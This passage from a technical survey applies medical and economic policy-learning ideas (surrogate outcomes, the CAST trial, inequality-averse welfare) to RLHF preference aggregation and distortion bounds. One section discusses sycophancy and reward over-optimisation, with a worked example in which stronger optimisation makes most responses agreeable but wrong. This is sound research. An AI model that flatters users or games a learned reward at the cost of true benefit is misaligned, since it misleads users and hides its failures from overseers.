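Which policy wins also depends on the opponent. If the two policies are compared directly and their rewards are independent of the prompt's difficulty, the steady policy wins $\tfrac12\sigma(-4)+\tfrac12\sigma(3)$, or 48.5%, of the time. The other policy therefore narrowly wins the direct comparison, even though it does worse against the baseline.

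The same conflict arises with medical outcomes. In an example from Parnas and colleagues, a treated patient's outcome is 0, 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability, and an untreated patient's is −0.1 or 1, also with equal probability. The treated patient does better in two thirds of comparisons, but the average outcome is 0.40 with treatment and 0.45 without.

The two criteria agree when a policy can choose freely for each prompt and pays no KL penalty. For a given prompt, a response's chance of beating the opponent,

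$$G(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big),$$

rises with its reward, so the same response is best on both criteria. They also nearly agree when all reward gaps are small. Near zero, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+z/4$, so the win rate is about one half plus a quarter of the average gap. Even at a gap of 1, this approximation gives 75% when the true figure is 73%. And they agree on the order of two policies if one policy's advantage over the opponent is at least as likely as the other's to exceed any given size.

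A limited model or a KL penalty can bring the conflict back. A limited model may have to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. With a KL penalty, maximising the win rate $G$ against a fixed opponent weights responses by $e^{G/\beta}$, while maximising the average reward $r$ weights them by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the opponent's reward is 0, two responses have rewards of 5 and 10, and $\beta=1$, the average-reward objective gives the second response about 150 times the weight of the first, while the win-rate objective gives it less than 1% more weight.

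Average reward seems the better criterion when some mistakes are much worse than others, but the estimated reward differences are only as accurate as the link function. They also measure how consistently raters choose one response over another, which may not match how much worse the other response is. For example, raters might reject an answer with an obvious typing error as consistently as one with a dangerous drug dose. Bradley–Terry would then assign the two errors the same reward gap, and more comparisons of this kind would not correct this.

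### Patients' preferences in treatment rules

Doctors have a related problem when a treatment improves one outcome and worsens another. A trial can measure how much an antipsychotic reduces symptoms and how much weight patients gain, but these measurements don't determine how much weight gain a given reduction in symptoms is worth. Medical researchers estimate that from the preferences people state or the decisions they make.

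One source is the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical treatments. *Patient Preferences for Treatment Attributes in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* reports such a survey in seven European countries. The treatments differed in effectiveness, safety and how patients take them. A conditional logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several options, estimated the value of each level of each attribute. Unlike most ratings of text, these choices give values to attributes that a trial can measure separately. Clinicians can also set the values, as in *Utility based approach in individualized optimal dose selection using machine learning methods*, which uses their judgments to weigh effectiveness against toxicity.

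Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, bring each patient's preferences into the rule and apply the method to antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia. Without special training, patients can't say how much weight they put on each outcome, as Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) explain in a lecture on the method. Butler and colleagues therefore give patients a questionnaire they can understand and infer a hidden preference from the answers. The rule then recommends the treatment with the best combination of outcomes for a patient with that preference. Butler and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of utility functions, the best rule is the same as for some weighted average of two outcomes, $\omega Y+(1-\omega)Z$. Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023), in *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating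 Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of treatments.

Where no questionnaire exists, Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, infer the weight $\omega$ from doctors' decisions. They assume that doctors try to choose what is best for each patient and succeed with a probability that may depend on the patient. The method has four steps:

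1. Use regressions to predict both outcomes under each treatment.
2. For a trial value of $\omega$, work out which treatment is best for each patient.
3. Fit a logistic regression for whether the doctor chose that treatment.
4. Repeat for other values of $\omega$, and keep the one that makes the doctors' decisions most probable.

If one treatment is better on both outcomes, it is best for any $\omega$, so the doctor's choice provides no evidence about the weight. For other choices to be informative, doctors have to be right more often than not, or at least not systematically wrong. Luckett and colleagues prove that, under their other conditions, it is enough for each decision to have a better than even chance of being right, even if $\omega$ varies between patients.

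In simulations with a true weight of 0.25, the accuracy of the doctors made a large difference:

| Patients | Doctors correct | Average estimate of $\omega$ (standard deviation) | Patients given the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.34 (0.24) | 12% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.25 (0.05) | 3% |
| 500 | 60% | 0.25 (0.08) | 4% |
| 500 | 80% | 0.25 (0.01) | 1% |

Luckett and colleagues' claim that their method improves on rules that maximise a single outcome did not hold in the hardest of these cases. With 100 patients and doctors who were right 60% of the time, the learned rule had an average value of 1.70, whereas maximising $Z$, the more important outcome, achieved 1.76. With 200 patients, the learned rule was ahead, at 1.82.

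They applied the method to records from STEP-BD, a large American study of bipolar disorder, in which doctors had to weigh relieving depression against the risk that an antidepressant would trigger mania. The learned rules improved the estimated scores for both depression and mania. The simplest rule prescribes an antidepressant when a weighted sum of patient characteristics is zero or more. A history of substance abuse lowers the sum by 0.646, which in practice rules out the drug. This part of the rule is plausible, because patients with this history seemed to do worse on antidepressants.

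The same rule adds 0.129 for being white, which can change the recommendation for a patient without that history. Kitagawa and Tetenov excluded race from their rules for job training. Luckett and colleagues included it because it helped predict who received antidepressants, and so might be a confounder. But a variable can be needed to correct for confounding without belonging in the rule. If doctors also misjudged the danger of mania for some group, the version where $\omega$ varies between patients could treat their error as a difference in what those patients want.

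## Whether ratings measure the welfare they stand for

Empirical welfare maximization assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. That was reasonable for the job-training study, which recorded earnings, and for RECOVERY, which recorded deaths. A rating records what someone thought of a response shortly after reading it. People may learn only much later, or never, whether the response was correct or helped its reader. In that case, the rating is a *proxy outcome*, like a blood test that stands in for survival in a drug trial.

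A proxy adds a term to regret that more data cannot reduce. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true welfare of a rule, $\tilde V(\pi)$ for its average proxy outcome, and $b(\pi)=\tilde V(\pi)-V(\pi)$ for the amount by which the proxy overstates welfare. For a learned rule $\hat\pi$ and any other rule $\pi$,

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[\tilde V(\pi)-\tilde V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[b(\hat\pi)-b(\pi)\big].$$

The EWM guarantee covers only the first bracket. The second bracket is zero if the proxy overstates every rule's welfare equally, but it tends to be positive because choosing the rule with the highest average proxy favours rules with a large $b$.

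### The heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors widely prescribed several drugs that could suppress the extra beats, believing this would prevent deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how suppression became an accepted measure of success. The FDA, the American drug regulator, held a conference with the manufacturers on whether approval should require trials that counted deaths. The experts disagreed, but most of the speakers favoured suppression, the cheaper measure. The FDA accepted it, although several of its members said that suppression did not guarantee a benefit.

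The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then counted deaths. Its investigators first gave 2,309 patients the drugs and kept the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so the proxy had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs after an average of ten months:

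| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo, about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths, according to a registry record hosted by Veeva.

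Doctors had been right that extra beats predict death. Their mistake was to infer that a drug which suppresses the beats must prevent deaths.

### When a proxy is safe to use

Medical statisticians usually call a proxy outcome a *surrogate*, a term unrelated to the surrogate losses of outcome-weighted learning. In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid one. If $S$ is the proxy, $A$ the treatment and $Y$ the true outcome, then

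$$P(Y\mid S,A,X)=P(Y\mid S,X).$$

Among patients with the same value of the proxy, the outcome should not depend on the treatment. In CAST, patients with the same number of extra heartbeats should have been equally likely to survive with or without the drug. Checking this requires data on deaths under both treatments, which researchers use a proxy to avoid collecting. A proxy that meets this condition for one drug may not meet it for another that works differently.

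The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the proxy, and improving the proxy helps patients on average, but the treatment harms them. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an invented example by Chen, Geng and Jia, who described the paradox in 2007. Two groups of patients look the same to their doctors:

| | Group 1 (30%) | Group 2 (70%) |
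|---|---|---|
| Extra beats suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Extra beats suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if not suppressed | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if suppressed | 98% | 99% |

Overall, the drug raises the rate of suppression from 31% to 93%, and suppression raises survival by an average of 30 percentage points. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%. Most of the additional suppression happens in group 2, where it hardly affects survival, while some patients in group 1 lose the suppression that was keeping them alive. Prentice's criterion would reveal the problem if someone had recorded deaths, because among patients whose extra beats continue, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% with it.

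Yin and colleagues propose a check that needs no data on deaths under the new treatment. It applies when the proxy and the outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment works only through the proxy. The check rules out the paradox if the proxy's average effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold, which depends on records from the old treatment and on how often the new one achieves the proxy. In this example the threshold is 37 percentage points and the effect is 30, so the check correctly fails to rule out the paradox. Using the check requires knowing the proxy's causal effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the two is not enough.

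*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that Tyler VanderWeele proposed asking about any proxy. Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy? Could some other factor explain why the proxy and the outcome are associated? Could the people whose proxy the treatment changes differ from those in whom the proxy affects the outcome? The invented example illustrates the third problem. CAST more likely involved the first, because every patient in the comparison had responded to a drug, but the mechanism was unknown when the investigators published their final analysis.

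### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Economists often want to know a programme's effect on employment or earnings many years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. In older data that include the long-run outcome, regress that outcome on the early measurements and on people's characteristics.
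2. In a new experiment with only early measurements, use the regression to predict everyone's long-run outcome. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average index with and without the treatment.

The method requires unconfoundedness in the experiment, and the early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. It also requires *comparability*, which means that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. For example, clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases. A misleading headline also attracts clicks, but from people who do not want the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate the headline. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

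Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later outcomes and built the index from data on 13,725 people at three other sites. The table compares the effect on employment so far with the nine-year effect the index predicts.

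| Quarters of data | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so extrapolating from the first six quarters would have overestimated it by more than 80%. The index's estimate was close to the truth. However, with six quarters of data, Athey and colleagues' own test rejects comparability, and without Prentice's criterion the same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. The close match is therefore encouraging evidence about one programme, and Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results.

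An index can also serve as the outcome when learning a policy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the goal was to raise revenue over 18 months. Policies learned from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. The estimated effects on the index matched those on actual 18-month revenue after the first month.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

A proxy must measure something stable to predict anything, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings do not. It draws on survey research about *non-attitudes*, the answers people give to questions they have no opinion about. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random.

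Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

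The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because in 392 of the 673 cases one prompt was more harmful than the other, so the scores should have differed. The other 281 cases are more informative because they compare prompts with the same meaning. In 29% of them, the two scores differed by more than 15 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. However, the 281 cases come from only three pairs of prompts.

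In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these to non-attitudes, as when one rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attribute another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, as when a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received two different scores. Non-attitudes may therefore be concentrated in exchanges where little is at stake.

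Less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. According to the abstract, this filtering also shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. But in the results section, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the mean by only about 6.6 points.

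These results show that the choice of raters matters, but the filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent and will also rate prompts as more harmful, so such raters could account for part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Why optimisation makes the error worse

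Raters can also be consistently wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews the evidence on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm what users believe even when it is false. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and found that raters in existing preference datasets were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. A reward model trained on more labels of this kind would learn the bias more accurately.

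Even a rare type of response can then do a lot of damage. Suppose that 89% of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, 10% are unusually helpful, and 1% are agreeable but wrong. The rewards learned from ratings are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, but the true benefits are 0, 1 and −1. The trained policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its learned reward, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

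| Policy | Helpful | Agreeable but wrong | Average reward | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| $\beta=1$ | 22% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 34% | 25% | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 15% | 82% | 1.80 | −0.67 |

The average reward rises throughout optimisation, while the average benefit rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Gao and colleagues found the same kind of decline in true performance when they optimised policies against imperfect reward models, and that they derived scaling laws for it. Rafailov and colleagues found that over-optimisation also affects methods such as DPO. A KL penalty limits the damage but does not correct the reward.

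Checking the reward on the old policy's responses would not have given much warning. Among the reference policy's responses, reward and benefit have a correlation of 0.61. Among those of the policy with $\beta=0.5$, the correlation is −0.39. The general rule, for the benefit $u$ of a response, is

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(u,r).$$

Slightly stronger optimisation raises the average benefit if benefit and reward are positively correlated among the *current* policy's responses. Data from the reference policy can show whether the first small step raises or lowers the benefit, but each further step depends on a different mix of responses. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues, whom Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also discuss, show that whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on the covariance between agreement with the user and the learned reward among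 the original policy's responses.

The surrogate index has the same weakness. Athey and colleagues show that the error from a failure of comparability depends on how much the link between the early measurements and the outcome has changed, and on how far the treatment shifts those measurements. A job programme shifts early employment as a side effect of helping people find work, whereas training on ratings raises the ratings as far as it can, so even a small failure of comparability can matter.

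### Learning from a lower bound

Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, build a possible error in the proxy into the learning problem. The recorded reward $R$ and the unseen true reward $R^*$ both lie between 0 and 1. The analyst supplies a *certificate* $U$ for each record, which may depend on the patient, the treatment and the recorded reward, and which guarantees that

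$$R^*\ge R-U.$$

The method then learns from $\max(R-U,0)$ in place of $R$. The average of this lower reward under a rule is a lower bound on the rule's true welfare. For example, suppose one treatment has a recorded reward of 0.7 and a certificate of 0.3, and another has 0.6 and 0.1. The lower rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, so the method chooses the second. If both certificates were 0.2, it would choose the first, as ordinary OWL would.

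Maximising the lower bound is again a weighted classification problem, so a hinge loss can replace the 0–1 loss. The guarantee applies to a rule drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which the method learns. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(Q)\ge\hat V_{\text{low}}(Q)-\Big(\frac2\kappa-1\Big)\left[\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta8\right].$$

Here $\hat V_{\text{low}}$ is the estimated average of the lower reward, $\kappa$ is the smallest propensity, $Q_0$ is a distribution over rules that the analyst chose before seeing the data, and $\eta$ is a constant. With 1,000 patients, propensities of one half, a KL divergence of 5, 95% confidence and the best $\eta$, the guaranteed welfare is about 0.19 below the estimate. In Ishikawa and Tamano's experiments, the method found better rules than standard methods did when the reward was very uncertain.

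The method needs a certificate that holds for every record and comes from a source other than the ratings. A laboratory instrument may have a known maximum error, but a person's rating of medical advice does not. Setting $U=R$ is always valid, but it makes every lower reward zero, so the data give no basis for choosing between rules. A developer might get useful certificates where experts or programs can check a response's claims, but would have to use very cautious ones elsewhere. Training would then favour responses that can be checked, even when other responses are better.

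### What medical safeguards would cost

The cheapest safeguard is to give raters some items twice. Repeating 5% of 100,000 comparisons adds only 5,000 labels and shows which raters and which kinds of question produce inconsistent ratings. Repetition cannot detect a consistent preference for agreeable answers.

Expert checks of accuracy can detect that preference, but each check costs more than a rating, and the experts should check responses from the newly trained policy. In the example above, an expert who checked 100 of the reference policy's responses would have a 37% chance of seeing none that were agreeable but wrong. After training with $\beta=0.5$, about a quarter of the new policy's responses would be agreeable but wrong.

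A closer equivalent of CAST would randomly assign users to the old or the new model and measure outcomes such as whether a student passes an exam. If half of the users succeed with the old model, the trial would need about 40,000 users in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Large companies have enough users. The main expense would be tracking their outcomes, and many uses of a chatbot have no clear outcome to record.

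Online platforms have experience with longer follow-up. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time.

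But the exceptions include changes to the quality of content, which training on ratings also changes. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The terms that limited clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effects. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time after three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

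Most of these experiments measure activity or revenue, which are also proxies for welfare. A flattering chatbot might keep its users for years without doing them any good. The participants also warned that an index validated on one kind of change, such as notifications, can mislead on another, such as ranking. Long experiments require engineering work and withhold improvements from the comparison group. Developers also tend to keep changing the product during them, so a two-year result may describe a series of models, most no longer in use.

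## Whose welfare is added up, and how

Even if every rating measured its rater's benefit exactly, a developer would still have to decide how to combine the benefits of different people. EWM takes the average, which economists call the *additive* or *utilitarian* criterion, so a large gain for one person can outweigh small losses for many others. Economists can also optimise criteria that give more weight to people who are badly off, with similar guarantees. Those criteria require outcomes that mean the same thing for everyone, such as earnings in dollars, and comparisons between responses do not provide them.

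### Criteria that favour the worse off

Suppose two people would have outcomes of 10 and 10 under one policy, and 4 and 18 under another. The averages are 10 and 11, so a utilitarian planner picks the second policy. A planner who dislikes inequality could use a *rank-dependent* criterion, which weights outcomes by people's position in the distribution. Let $F_\pi^{-1}(t)$ be the outcome of the person a fraction $t$ of the way up from the bottom under policy $\pi$. Gini-weighted welfare is

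$$W_{\text{Gini}}(\pi)=\int_0^1 2(1-t)\,F_\pi^{-1}(t)\,dt .$$

The poorer half of the population gets three quarters of the weight, so the second policy scores $0.75\times4+0.25\times18=7.5$ and the first scores 10. The score equals the average outcome multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality.

Kitagawa and Tetenov extended EWM to a family of such criteria in 2021. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, worst-case regret still shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$ for a class of VC dimension $v$, which no method can improve on.

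Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, maximise the average outcome of the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the population:

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_\pi^{-1}(t)\,dt .$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst outcome anyone has, which Fan and colleagues connect to John Rawls's principle of favouring the least advantaged. In the two-person example, the equal policy wins for any $\alpha$ below 0.875. The difficulty in estimating $W_\alpha$ is that the worst-off people change with the policy. A standard identity helps:

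$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\eta-Y(\pi(X)),0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the expectation is an ordinary average, so doubly robust methods apply, and regret again shrinks at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for a fixed policy class. Dividing by $\alpha$ makes the estimate noisier when the target group is small.

In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated examples, the choice of criterion determines whether a person is treated. Treatment raises the person's expected outcome from 20.5 to 21 but also raises the outcome's standard deviation from 1 to 3. EWM treats this person, while a planner concerned with the bottom tenth would not. In the job-training data, rules aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% did reasonably well on a range of criteria, whereas rules aimed at the average could leave the bottom quarter much worse off.

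A *quantile* criterion maximises the outcome at one chosen rank, such as the tenth percentile. It ignores everything below that rank, so halving the incomes of the poorest 5% would not change the score. Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, cover this and many other criteria with one formula,

$$W(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[\,U\big(Y(\pi(X)),\,X,\,b(\pi)\big)\big],$$

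where $b(\pi)$ stands for features of the whole outcome distribution, such as its quantiles. Replacing income by its logarithm would not need this generality, because the result is still an average of individual scores. Like Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's penalised welfare maximization, their method chooses among ever larger classes of rules, and it has a similar regret guarantee. Some criteria that fit the formula look hard to defend. A planner who minimises the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median can succeed by making the rich poorer without helping anyone.

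Trial data identify all of these criteria, because they depend only on how outcomes are distributed under the policy.

### What pooled comparisons maximise

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response A to response B by 3 units of reward, and 40% prefer B by 6. The average favours B:

$$0.6\times3-0.4\times6=-0.6 .$$

But A wins most of the comparisons. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model,

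$$P(A\succ B)=0.6\,\sigma(3)+0.4\,\sigma(-6)\approx0.573 .$$

A reward model fitted to the pooled labels therefore scores A higher by $\log(0.573/0.427)$, or about 0.29. With a KL weight of $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that chooses each response half the time, the trained model answers with A 95% of the time. Maximising average reward with the same penalty would give A 0.2% of the time. The minority's stronger preference adds very little to its share of wins because the logistic curve flattens.

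No method could correct this from one comparison per rater. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29 produces exactly the same data, and there A really does have the higher average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this impossibility. They also work out what pooled training does instead. If all pairs of responses are equally common in the data, the best-fitting reward $r$ satisfies, for every response $a$,

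$$\sum_b P(a\succ b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

The right side rises with $r(a)$, so the reward model ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. This voting rule is called the *Borda count*. It gives the same order as average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The two orders can differ when some responses divide raters more than others do.

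Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, because they can help their favourite by voting against its closest rival. But it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be an advantage.

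The outcome also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give this example with two equally common types of rater:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks response 2 first. If response 3 makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 first, however much data it has. Two-stage RLHF has the same weakness here. It avoided this problem in the earlier three-response example because a single reward function explained all the labels, which is generally impossible for a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters.

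### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's loss of average utility by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method learns. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma[u(x)-u(y)])$, where $\gamma$ sets how consistently users choose the option with higher utility. At $\gamma=5$, a user whose utilities differ by 1, the largest possible gap, chooses the better option 99.3% of the time.

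The bounds, for unlimited data, involve the quantity

$$D(\gamma)=\frac\gamma2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is 1.08 at $\gamma=1$, 2.53 at $\gamma=5$ and 5.00 at $\gamma=10$.

| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D(\gamma)$ | At least $D(\gamma)$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D(\gamma)$ | $D(\gamma)$ |
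| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(\gamma)^2$; at least about $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is large | At least exponential in $\gamma$; no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

Munos and colleagues introduced *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. It does this by treating training as a game between two policies and finding an equilibrium.

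The guarantee for NLHF comes from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and its average slope from 0 to $\gamma$ is $\ell=(\sigma(\gamma)-\tfrac12)/\gamma$. For utilities between 0 and 1, this gives a bound on the win rate in terms of the average utilities $\bar u$:

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\gamma\big[\tfrac14\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\big].$$

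The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If $x$ is the NLHF policy and $y$ is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, so the ratio of $y$'s average utility to $x$'s is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\gamma)$.

To see why no method can do better, let $\gamma=5$ and suppose that 19.9% of users have utility 1 for response $a$ and 0 for every other response. The remaining 80.1% have utility 0 for $a$ and 0.1 for every other response. Every pair of responses then splits the vote evenly, so the data give no way to distinguish $a$ from the others, even though its average utility is 0.199 and theirs is 0.080. A method can only guess, and with many responses it will almost always miss $a$. People make more errors when they care less, so raters' errors carry information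 about how much they care. The bound grows with $\gamma$ because raters make fewer errors when $\gamma$ is larger, and perfectly consistent raters would reveal nothing about how much they care.

RLHF can do far worse when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can rarely produce. Suppose that $\gamma=10$ and that one user in a thousand has utility 1 for response $b$ and 0 for $a$ and $c$, while the rest have utility 0.1 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. Response $b$ beats $c$ in 0.10% of comparisons, and $a$ beats $c$ in 0.06%. If $c$ appears thousands of times as often as the others, the reward model ranks $b$ above $a$ because $b$ beats $c$ more often. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never produces $c$, so the policy effectively chooses between $a$ and $b$. RLHF picks $b$, whose average utility is about a hundredth of $a$'s. NLHF would pick $a$, which wins 73%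 of its direct comparisons with $b$.

This case is extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Their analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out errors in generalising between prompts. NLHF doesn't recover the intensity of preferences either, and like RLHF it chooses A in the 60–40 example. Dividing those rewards by 6 to fit the 0–1 scale gives average utilities of 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so both methods lose a quarter of the achievable utility.

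### Guarantees for groups

An NLHF policy that does well on average can still serve some groups badly. A chatbot that knows something about its users can give them different answers, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to extend the distortion guarantee to many groups at once. If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run NLHF separately in each. But one user may be young, an expert and a parent, and ten such characteristics create up to 1,024 combinations, most with few raters.

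*Groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF) keeps one candidate policy per group. It answers each user with a weighted mixture of the candidates for that user's groups, and adjusts the weights and the candidates after each comparison. With unlimited data, every group's distortion is at most $D(\gamma)$ relative to the best single policy for that group. If the method also chooses which of $m$ responses to show, the error in its win-rate guarantee shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{m/n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the expected number of raters from the group, and depends on the number of groups only logarithmically. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best that any single policy for the group could achieve.

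Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using each person's ratings to simulate one comparison and held-out ratings to measure welfare. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion in whichever group fared worst, averaged over runs.

| Method | Coffee | Personas |
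|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice among responses | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-served group of coffee drinkers, learning one policy for everybody was worse than choosing at random, and GLHF was only slightly better than random choice. These simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher. In that case $D(\gamma)$ is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, but GLHF's advantage over NLHF persisted with noisier choices. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and they call both studies exploratory. Neither study involved training a language model.

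If a developer must give everybody the same policy, a different approach is to protect the group that benefits least. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise

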